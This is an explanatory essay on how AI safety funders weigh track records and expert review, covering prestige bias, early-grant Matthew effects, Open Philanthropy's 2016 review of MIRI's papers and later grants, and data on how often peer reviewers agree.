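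The experiment used a single paper, and few pairs of authors differ in fame as much as Smith and Inoua. The disadvantage for unknown authors may also be smaller in ordinary reviewing. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who accepted judged the paper less harshly, and the difference from verdicts on the unsigned paper was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained.

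In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) studied a more ordinary range of authors, those who had submitted 500 papers to a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and assigned two from each group to every paper. One group could see the authors' names and employers (*single-blind* review), and the other could not (*double-blind* review).

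They then estimated how much the names changed the odds of a favourable score for papers that the double-blind reviewers had rated equally. A famous author, meaning one with at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at this conference, multiplied the odds by 1.63. An author from one of the top 50 universities multiplied them by 1.58, and one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook by 2.10. A famous author would therefore raise a 30% chance of a favourable score to 41%, and an author from one of those companies would raise it to 47%.

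These estimates may be too high. *The role of author identities in peer review* refers readers to published concerns about the study's design and methods. One reason for caution is that the researchers had at most two double-blind scores to measure each paper's quality, and reviewers often disagreed. If famous authors did write better papers, two scores would have captured only part of the difference, and the rest would have looked like an effect of fame. The experiment by Huber and colleagues does not have this problem because everyone judged the same paper.

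Tomkins and colleagues recount an older experiment that shows how easy it is to misread such results. The psychologists Peters and Ceci took twelve published papers and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names from obscure institutions. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often because of supposedly serious flaws in method. Prestige bias could explain this, but so could inconsistent reviewing, since new reviewers might have rejected some of the papers even under the original names and institutions.

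Other results are mixed. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found weak evidence of such bias in reviews of abstracts. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) describes a large field study, led by Tim Pleskac, in which hiding names affected fairness in more complicated ways than many expect. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* points out that controlled experiments are rare, often cover only one journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions.

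Hiding authors' names may also have a drawback. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that double-blind review reduced prestige bias less than the researchers had hoped and made reviewers disagree more. They may have disagreed more because they lost useful information, or because they were no longer all swayed by the same famous names.

Anonymity is also hard to achieve in a small field. Tomkins and colleagues cite work by Hill and Provost, whose software could identify who wrote unsigned papers with 40–50% accuracy, and with 80% accuracy when the author had published at least 100 papers. A specialist in agent foundations would probably recognise a MIRI paper within a page.

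Prestige seems to matter most when readers are unsure about the work. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) examined articles that scientists had published before the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed them as investigators, a prestigious position in American biomedicine. The appointment could not have improved those articles, but it slightly increased their citations for a short time, compared with a closely matched sample. The increase was larger when an article's quality was more uncertain or the scientist had been less well known. It was nearly twice as great for papers in lower-profile journals, according to The Scientist's *The HHMI Bump*. AI safety funders are often very unsure about quality, so reputation may influence them more than it influences biologists, although the study measured citations, not grants.

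### How an early grant becomes a record

Past grants are part of a researcher's record, and some of them go to people who were only slightly luckier than others. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) measured how winning such a grant affects later success. The *Matthew effect*, a term from the sociologist Robert Merton, is the tendency of people who have already had success to receive more of it. The paper studied a Dutch programme for researchers with recent doctorates, which ranked its applicants and funded everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off had almost the same scores, so later differences between them were probably due to the grant.

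Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in research funding than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. That grant did not lead them to publish more, and their work was not cited more. Among the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers.

Part of this gap arose because only 40% of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. Among those who applied, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won. Their lower application rate therefore explains roughly 5 of the 16 percentage points. The rest may reflect the status of having won before, or the first grant may have given the winners time to write better proposals.

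The effect seems to be smaller elsewhere. Other researchers repeated the analysis with almost 110,000 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, 20% of the winners and 18% of the losers later won a grant. The winners applied more often, but the researchers found no consistent sign that reviewers scored them higher because of their earlier success. Across all applicants, the figures were 26% and 15%, so most of that gap probably came from differences that existed before the first grant. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that some concentration of money is reasonable because researchers differ in quality.

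There is also little sign that narrowly winning a first grant makes someone a better researcher. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that British winners went on to raise more money but their other academic results were no better overall, although women who won gained in citations. *Early-career setback and future career impact* found that Americans who narrowly missed a grant later outperformed those who narrowly won. The six-funder analysis suggests this was because the losers who applied again were an especially strong group.

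A previous grant on an applicant's CV is some evidence of ability, but it is weak evidence if the decision to award it was close. The funder can ask for the earlier reviews or scores to see how close it was, and can also look at what the applicant did with the money.

### When the people leave

An organisation keeps its name when its staff change, so its reputation can outlast the people who earned it. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund had this in mind when they closed it instead of passing its name to their successors. PIBBSS had changed leaders by the time it received the $25,000. Nora Ammann, who co-founded it and had led it since 2021, left the leadership in June 2024 but kept a seat on the board. Lucas Teixeira, whom the regrantor did not know well, was now research director. Most of the record that had impressed the regrantor dated from when Ammann was in charge.

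The regrantor also feared that PIBBSS was moving away from unusual ideas towards more conventional interpretability research. Ammann replied that the change had begun with her own thinking in the summer of 2023, not with the new leadership, and was part of PIBBSS's strategy by early 2024. After two years she had not been entirely happy with its concrete research results. She had seen theoretical projects that seemed compelling but led nowhere because nothing forced them to make testable predictions. So an outside donor had called PIBBSS's record decent when Ammann, who knew it best, was already trying to improve on it. Teixeira described the changes as updates to the founding vision, not a departure from it.

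An organisation's leaders shape some parts of its record more than others. Teixeira explained that a committee helped select PIBBSS's summer fellows and mentors made the final decisions. If the committee and mentors stay, the fellowship's past results remain fairly good evidence about its future. PIBBSS's smaller programme for affiliated researchers followed the tastes of Teixeira and his team more closely, so its past results could be weaker evidence of what a new director would choose.

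For each of an organisation's best past results, a funder can ask who chose the problem, who did the work and whether those people are still there. If the main researcher has left, the funder may do better to fund that person instead. If the same people have moved to a new agenda, their record is still evidence of how well they work, but weaker evidence of whether their new problem is worth solving.

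### What newcomers lose

Funders who rely on track records put people without a record at a disadvantage. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences with 21,535 published articles. Newcomers to a conference contributed a smaller share of its articles when reviewers could see authors' names, even after the researchers allowed for the conference's size, age and reputation. Conferences that hide names may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it is consistent with the results of Huber and colleagues.

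A funder may eventually see poor results from a weak researcher it funded on reputation, but it is unlikely to notice the mistake of turning away a good researcher with no reputation, because that person may leave the field. The Dutch applicants who lost and did not apply again had almost the same scores as the winners.

The Long-Term Future Fund manager had a lower bar for newcomers than for known researchers with a specific project. The manager thought paying a capable person to find out whether they are suited to AI safety was a very good use of money, because if it goes well, the fund has in a sense paid for a lifetime of good research. Suppose ten newcomers receive $50,000 each, and nine leave the field after a year. If the tenth stays for twenty years and does excellent work they would not otherwise have done, the $500,000 may have been well spent.

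A good record can also make a grant matter less. The PIBBSS regrantor said his donation made less difference than it might have, because an organisation with that record and such a large budget could probably find money elsewhere. A funder who gives only to people with excellent references may make few embarrassing mistakes and still achieve little, since other funders can read the same references.

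Giving a newcomer a small trial grant reduces the money lost on a wrong guess, but the funder still has to judge the work when the trial ends. If only a few people understand the newcomer's subject, the funder will probably have to ask one of them, and that person may well be the newcomer's mentor.

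## What happened when Open Philanthropy had MIRI's papers reviewed?

The best-documented spot-check in AI safety funding took place in 2016, when Open Philanthropy tried to judge MIRI by its research instead of its reputation. Open Philanthropy's staff had talked to MIRI for years and thought well of its early writing on the danger from AI, but they could not tell whether its mathematics was any good. So they asked twelve experts to examine a few recent results, then published their own conclusions and many of the reviews.

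### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for the results from the previous 18 months that it considered most noteworthy. The foundation wanted the selection to favour newer staff, because that would help it judge what another new researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, who now advised the foundation. The review covered five items:

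- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, about software that reasons about its own proofs (the theorem-prover paper)
- *Inductive Coherence*, about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, about making predictions when the answers may arrive very late
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft about approximation algorithms
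- a result on "logical induction" that MIRI had not yet written up

Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei were the foundation's *technical advisors*, experts it consulted regularly about work it could not judge itself. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as *external reviewers*. Each paper went to two of these reviewers, except the theorem-prover paper, for which the foundation struggled to find even one person with the right background. No outsider reviewed the logical induction result, because MIRI wanted to keep it confidential at that stage. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, and both wrote reviews.

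*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) reproduces the email in which Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, set out the questions. External reviewers mostly assessed research quality, judging whether the reasoning was sound, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of the subject. They measured difficulty by estimating who else could do the work and how long it would take, for example a graduate student in their department working for a month. The advisors mostly assessed impact, judging how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda and how much further results of this kind would reduce the risk from AI.

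Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and had many conversations with its staff. When all the reviews were in, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the technical advisors met for a day to discuss them.

### What two of the papers were about

Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will check its own successor in the same way, so the old program has to show that a proof checker much like its own is trustworthy. This is difficult because, as the logician Kurt Gödel showed, a consistent logical system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A program therefore cannot fully establish that a successor using exactly the same logic is trustworthy.

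The theorem-prover paper gets round this with a series of assumptions, each stronger than the next. A program whose assumption is strong enough for three layers of trust can approve a successor with two layers. That successor can approve one with a single layer, which can approve one last version. The assumptions are that certain enormous infinite sets exist, which is commonly assumed in this part of logic. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar wrote software that automatically produces the necessary proofs in HOL, a logic that existing proof-checking programs use, but they did not build a program that updates itself.

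*Inductive Coherence* is about a different problem, how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Nobody knows the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of pi, and a sensible person would say there is about a 1 in 10 chance that it is 7. Standard probability theory requires the probability to be 0 or 1, even for someone who has no time to calculate the digit, because the definition of pi already settles it. The paper presents an algorithm whose probabilities settle down as it runs for longer, while respecting known logical connections. For example, if two statements are known to be incompatible, their probabilities add up to at most 1.

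The algorithm is far too slow to use. A reviewer pointed out that its running time grows double-exponentially. If it needed 2 to the power of 2<sup>n</sup> steps, n = 5 would take about 4 billion steps and n = 6 about 18 billion billion. Soares replied that MIRI wanted a theory of ideal reasoning, not practical algorithms, and that earlier theories of that kind described methods no computer could carry out at all.

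### What the reviewers concluded

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, both groups found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After talking to its advisors, Open Philanthropy compared the total output with what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in that time.

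The theorem-prover paper was the main exception. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the external reviewer's estimate that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and that it would take one of them well under a year. One of the advisors called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but also rated it less promising than usual as safety research. They expected advanced AI to use logic where it helped, but not to reason mainly by proving theorems. The other advisor who read it had similar doubts but thought it about as promising as most of the safety research they had seen. The paper could therefore be excellent evidence of the MIRI researchers' ability but much weaker evidence that their work would make AI safer.

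Opinions of *Optimal Predictors* varied widely. The two external reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* agreed that it was a modest result but disagreed about how hard it would be to reproduce. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert such as a junior professor would need a couple of weeks, and another month or two to write a formally correct proof.

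The advisors generally did not believe that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. Some thought solving them would help but would be hard. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data.

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* justified the work by arguing that people need theoretical knowledge to design agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined, and that research on the foundations would make this easier later. Soares thought he and the advisors mostly agreed that early advanced AI would probably lack such foundations. He was more pessimistic than they were about making it safe without them, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI people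 built first. Reviewing the papers could not settle either disagreement, because both were about systems that did not yet exist.

### Why MIRI still received $500,000

MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because it had reservations about the research, and gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. Open Philanthropy admitted that it could have made a case for any annual grant from nothing to $1.5 million.

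One reason to give anything was that the foundation did not fully trust its own verdict. MIRI had worked on these problems for many years when hardly anyone else did. Christiano, who had thought about them longer than the other advisors, was the most optimistic about MIRI. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could do a lot of good, because universities and government funders were unlikely to support it.

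Open Philanthropy had other reasons to fund MIRI that had little to do with the papers. As early as 2001, MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right goals, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. The foundation expected MIRI to draw more technical people into the field and valued its unusual pessimism, which might help others notice how standard methods could fail. MIRI had also begun research on machine learning in May 2016, too recently to review, and its senior staff had given a lot of time to the evaluation. The spot-check therefore seems to have influenced the size of the grant more than the decision to make one.

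The foundation also chose the sum to show others what it thought of MIRI. MIRI's next public fundraiser went badly. With four days left, it had raised about $384,000, compared with $955,000 from its 2015 fundraisers. One critic suspected that the published review had discouraged donors. Soares also worried that donors expected Open Philanthropy to pay for everything.

### What Soares had predicted

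Before the reviews, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the verdicts. Soares estimated the chances that each written paper would get a "bad", "meh" or "good" response from external reviewers, and warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither external reviewer was impressed |
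| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both external reviewers were critical |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| Theorem-prover paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | The only external reviewer praised it highly |

The first three papers each had two external reviews, and the last had one. If his percentages apply to each reviewer separately, they imply about 1.2 good verdicts from these seven reviews. The actual number was one, or perhaps two if an outsider liked *Optimal Predictors*. His overall expectation was close, but four papers are too few to show how good a forecaster he was.

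He did not expect the praise to go to the theorem-prover paper. He had thought most reviewers would fail to understand it and a few would find it very exciting. But Open Philanthropy had taken trouble to find a specialist, who was more likely to appreciate it. Kumar was also an experienced contributor to HOL, and the paper had already appeared at a specialist conference. The paper may have been the best fit for its reviewer and the best piece of conventional computer science in the sample.

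Soares also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One external reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* reported problems in the main proof, and MIRI responded with a note of clarifications.

Soares predicted most of the cool reception in advance, which showed that he had not invented an excuse afterwards. But his prediction did not show that the reviewers were wrong, because a group doing weak research could make the same forecast if it knew how outsiders saw its work.

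How much a poor review should count against MIRI depends on how often reviewers would recognise real progress. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI is making real progress, and that a reviewer would praise 20% of its papers if it is and 10% if it is not. A poor review then multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.9, which lowers the chance to 47%. If the reviewer would praise 60% of the papers instead of 20% when MIRI is making real progress, a poor review lowers the chance to 31%. MIRI thought the first case was closer to the truth, and its critics thought the second was.

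Praise is also more informative than criticism under the first set of figures. A favourable review would raise the chance from 50% to 67%. If MIRI was right that experts seldom liked its work, a funder should have paid more attention when one did.

### Did the reviewers lack context?

MIRI thought the sample was poorly suited to the exercise. It had counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as a single result, because the interesting discovery was that their methods did not fit together. *Inductive Coherence* presents a method that respects logical connections between statements. *Asymptotic Convergence* presents one that learns from patterns, so it can give sensible odds for later digits of pi after seeing many earlier ones. The simplest way to get one of these abilities interfered with the other. Soares agreed that neither paper was especially compelling alone, and he called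 one of the harshest reviews "quite good".

In a later discussion he said that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week. He thought the hard part was noticing that there were two separate abilities and that they conflicted. Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, had similarly said he expected the ideas that eventually helped make AI safe to have simple cores, which reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. If so, reviewers who judge papers by the difficulty of their proofs may give the most useful work low scores. The claim is also hard to test, because many ideas that look trivial are trivial.

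MIRI's fifth choice was a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, about how agents can learn about other agents as capable as themselves. Soares gave it a better than 40% chance of a good verdict, higher than he gave any paper in the review. Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria. One reason may have been that the paper drew on earlier work MIRI had done with Christiano.

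The two sides had also misunderstood each other. Soares later said he had given low forecasts to warn Beckstead that these papers were poor evidence of MIRI's technical ability. He was surprised when the foundation gave considerable weight to its own advisors' opinions of them, and believed it had taken him to mean only that the external reviews would be poor evidence. He also blamed himself for misleading Dewey, who had asked which specific failure would occur if programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares had tried to name one instead of explaining that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. When Dewey wrote down what he had learned halfway through, Soares found many misunderstandings, so some of the 100 hours had gone into an argument MIRI was not making.

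A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found it hard to imagine a fairer review, since Open Philanthropy had hired suitable experts, and Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. If even they needed far more explanation, he wrote, MIRI began to look like a mystical tradition, and it was simpler to conclude that its research was not very good. He also thought MIRI should have submitted whatever would most impress academics, because donors already doubted its technical ability. Soares replied that Open Philanthropy's conditions left MIRI few papers to choose from, because it had published only ten on its research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

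Some evidence supported MIRI. A mathematician who donated to it that year said its staff had repeatedly failed to explain ideas to him, such as why decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) might matter for AI safety, and then succeeded more than a year later. He also thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair, because stating a new problem precisely can be harder than solving it. Steinhardt, one of the advisors, replied that the reviewers had considered this. One had asked, for example, why the properties defined in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones to study, and had not found an answer in the paper.

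If an organisation submits its best work and experts are unimpressed, a funder can reasonably expect the rest to be no better. That inference was weaker here because Open Philanthropy had excluded some of the work MIRI might have chosen. But it made sense for Open Philanthropy to prefer papers by newer staff, because the larger grant would have paid for several new researchers, and recent hires' papers were better evidence of what those researchers would produce than the achievements of MIRI's founders. The sample was much poorer evidence of whether the whole programme was worth pursuing, which depended on how the results fitted together and what kind of AI people would build.

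### Dewey's estimate

In a 2017 essay, Dewey explained his own views and warned that some of his colleagues and advisors disagreed with parts of it. MIRI's case, as he understood it, was that advanced AI would have enormous effects and that people might be unable to correct it once it became capable enough. Without a satisfying theory of how such a system should reason, its designers would make mistakes, and even small mistakes could be catastrophic, so they needed to develop the theory first. Soares called this a decent summary, although he expected most serious flaws to produce a system that did not work or was obviously unsafe, not a catastrophe.

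Dewey thought that if researchers did little other safety work, a mature version of MIRI's theory would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected researchers to do other work, some of which he thought was more promising. In particular, they might train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He did not know of anyone who had used a complete mathematical description of this kind, such as AIXI, to find or fix a fault in a real AI system.

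He also considered whether reviewers had been unimpressed because they lacked context. He accepted that MIRI's unusual writing style and position outside universities had probably put some researchers off. But he thought the reviewers' descriptions of the papers were generally thoughtful and accurate, and several had praised the theorem-prover paper. If communication had been the main problem, he would have expected more confused and dismissive reviews. After long conversations with the technical advisors, he was also fairly sure that their opinions reflected their knowledge of the subject.

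This is the best reply to MIRI's complaint, but a reviewer can describe a theorem correctly and still not see why someone would want it. Dewey believed that MIRI's work in decision theory was a significant advance even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He attributed their lack of interest to social dynamics and poor communication. He rejected the same explanation for computer scientists because a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory had convinced him it was good, and he knew of no similar group of AI researchers.

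Dewey still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of this research, because few other funders would. He respected MIRI's staff and thought it would be wrong to give their view only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his own. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether the approach was more promising than he believed, and he was ambivalent about funding MIRI's growth.

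### One very positive review

By then MIRI had written up the result on logical induction. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the probability the reasoner gives to the statement.

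Suppose the reasoner sets a price of 50 cents for every share in "this digit of pi is 7", for digits nobody has calculated. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells these shares collects 50 cents each time and pays out 10 cents on average. Or suppose the reasoner sets a price of 12 cents for each of the ten statements about a single digit, from "it is 0" to "it is 9". The trader sells one share of each for a total of $1.20 and pays out exactly $1, whatever the digit is.

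A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices prevent any trading strategy from earning unlimited profits, provided that a reasonably fast program can compute the strategy and that the strategy risks only a limited amount. To meet this condition, the prices must eventually reflect both the patterns in the digits and the logical connections between statements, which MIRI had struggled to combine.

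The result was still far from a practical tool. *Logical Induction* (2016) compares its method with an ideal theory of prediction that no computer can implement, and presents the method as a first step towards models of agents that can reason about themselves.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It had planned a more thorough reassessment in 2018 but moved sooner, largely because of one very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom both the wider field and at least one close advisor considered outstanding. Before this, Open Philanthropy had found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it was less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like an exceptionally strong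 endorsement.

The critic who had compared MIRI to a mystical tradition had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be no more favourable than the last. He conceded the bet, and the winner had him send the money to MIRI.

Most of the advisors had not changed their minds, and the balance of their opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. The foundation said it would not normally make such a grant based on one review, but it was now much more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. An enthusiastic review from one well-qualified expert can do a lot to support this modest claim, even when most experts disagree, but much less to support the claim that the research would probably succeed.

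A philosopher of science objected to relying so heavily on one anonymous reviewer. She wanted a panel, because a single expert may be biased or miss something, and she pointed out that *Logical Induction* had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. (Parts of it had appeared at a conference in 2017.) When she asked Open Philanthropy about its criteria, it said it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. Outsiders therefore could not check the arguments or the claim that the reviewer was outstanding. In 2016 they could at least read the arguments, although they did not know who had made them.

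A defender of the grant replied that Open Philanthropy had explained most of its reasons in 2016 and had deliberately relied on the judgement of individuals. He also doubted that an established group of experts existed from which to choose a panel. But the foundation had consulted something like a panel in 2016 and had not liked what it heard about the research. The 2017 review added to those opinions, though it clearly had a great effect on the funding.

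The number of people the foundation had approached before it found an enthusiast also matters, as it does when a grantee chooses its own referees. If each qualified researcher has a 10% chance of becoming very enthusiastic about work that is not valuable, a funder who asks ten has a 65% chance of finding at least one enthusiast. Open Philanthropy did not say how many it had asked.

### Larger grants and a change of direction

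Open Philanthropy gave MIRI two more grants and let a committee set each amount by combining its members' separate judgements. For the last and largest grant, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) repeats the previous year's brief explanation that the foundation saw the main arguments for and against much as it had in earlier write-ups.

| Year | Grant | Main influence on the amount |
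|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Reservations about the research, balanced against MIRI's other contributions |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | One very positive review, and less concern about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Combined judgements of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Combined judgements of a committee |

The four grants totalled about $14.6 million, and the foundation published by far the most evidence for the smallest. A second review like the one in 2016 would also have been harder, because MIRI had begun to keep most of its new results private in 2018.

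Researchers still disagreed about MIRI's approach years later. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) called it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to making advanced AI safe.

A MIRI staff member has since written that a research push in 2020 and 2021 "didn't pan out". More recently, donations have paid for an AI governance team, a book and the campaign around it. The staff member describes MIRI as a place that tries unusual things, most of which will fail, and advises donors who want a specific, predictable product to give less to MIRI.

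The failed push does not prove that the 2016 reviewers were right. MIRI kept much of the work private, so outsiders cannot easily tell how closely it resembled the agenda the reviewers had examined. Research with a 10% chance of success will also usually fail, even if funding it was a sensible bet.

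## How much can a funder learn from expert review of a few papers?

A funder who sends an organisation's papers to expert reviewers, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI's in 2016, has to decide which papers to send and how many people should read each one. Both choices limit what the reviews can show, even if every reviewer is competent and honest.

### Choosing the papers

An organisation's best papers show what its staff can do when things go well. They matter most to a funder who hopes for a few large successes and doesn't mind many failures. But comparing best papers favours large organisations. Suppose two groups do equally good work, and the quality of their papers follows the same bell curve. If one has 5 papers and the other has 50, the smaller group's best paper will typically be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and the larger group's about 2.2.

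Expert review of a random sample of an organisation's papers shows the usual standard of its work, and therefore what another year of funding would probably buy. The funder has to draw the sample from a full list, because a grantee asked for typical papers will probably leave out the embarrassing ones.

Reviewing the most influential papers shows whether other researchers have been building on sound work. A mistake in one of these papers can mislead many people. But they have had the most readers, who may already have found the worst mistakes, so a favourable review is weak evidence about the papers that hardly anyone has read.

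For a random sample, a funder can calculate how likely it is to come across poor work. If a proportion p of an organisation's papers are flawed, the chance that a sample of n papers contains at least one flawed paper is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

Suppose 20% of an organisation's papers have a serious flaw and the funder picks five at random for review. The chance that all five are sound is 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 33%, so the chance that at least one is flawed is 67%. If reviewers catch only half of all flaws, each paper has a 10% chance of being found flawed, and the chance of catching at least one flawed paper in five falls to 41%. The funder would therefore receive five clean reports on this organisation 59% of the time.

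The formula assumes the organisation has many papers to draw from. MIRI had published only ten on its research agendas in the 15 months before its review. If two out of ten papers are flawed, a random sample of five will include at least one of them 78% of the time. Reviewers who catch half of the flaws in the papers they read will report at least one 44% of the time.

Clean reviews of five papers rule out very little. Even if reviewers never miss a flaw, an organisation with flaws in 45% of its papers has a 5% chance of getting five clean reviews. If reviewers miss half of the flawed papers, an organisation with flaws in 90% of its papers has the same chance.

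A funder who can afford ten reviews could send ten papers to one reviewer each, or five papers to two reviewers each. If 20% of papers are flawed and each reviewer independently catches half of the flaws, the funder has a 65% chance of catching at least one flaw with ten papers and a 56% chance with five. Reviewing more papers is the better way to find out whether an organisation makes mistakes. A second reviewer is more useful for judging one particular paper, or for checking that a flaw the first reviewer reported is real.

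### How often reviewers agree

The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, have twice sent about a tenth of their submissions to two separate committees to see whether the verdicts matched. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and looked back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran the second in 2021 and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In the second experiment, the committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

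| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed about acceptance | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | 51% |

If two committees each accepted papers at random, at the acceptance rate of 22.7%, they would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35% of them. The real committees disagreed on fewer, but a paper that one committee accepted had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other.

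The two committees agreed least about the papers they thought were best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The committees also reached opposite verdicts on 24 papers even though each was unanimous.

Many of these disagreements were mild. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee leaders what the other committee had written, 48% of those who answered said the paper had been borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. The organisers eventually rejected four papers for a fatal flaw after one committee had recommended accepting them. A whole committee can therefore miss a serious mistake, and most AI safety funders have fewer readers than a committee.

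The experiments have weaknesses. The 2014 committees accepted so few papers that the share on which they would agree could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 62%. In 2021 some authors put more effort into answering whichever set of reviews looked more promising, which could have made the verdicts differ more.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, found even less agreement about grants. They reproduced the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality in their scores or their written comments. Hamilton (2018) reports one reason in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. Each reviewer was fairly consistent, but reviewers who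 listed the same number of weaknesses could give very different scores. A funder who receives a 4 out of 10 should therefore read the reasons before deciding that the reviewer thought the work was poor.

However, all 25 applications had already won funding, and reviewers find it harder to agree on a ranking when every application is good. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, examined 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than from who reviewed them. They estimated it at 0.34 for one review and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the best two thirds of the applications, a standard estimate of reliability fell to zero.

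*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* similarly found that pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether a weaker application deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the top applications. Some of this gap would arise by chance if few applications were good enough to fund. Pairs who knew the subject better did not agree more often.

Reviewers agree more after discussion, but this can mislead a funder. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. The members of each panel had persuaded one another but had come no closer to the other panels' views of the same applications. Agreement that appears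 only after a meeting is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between verdicts reviewers wrote beforehand.

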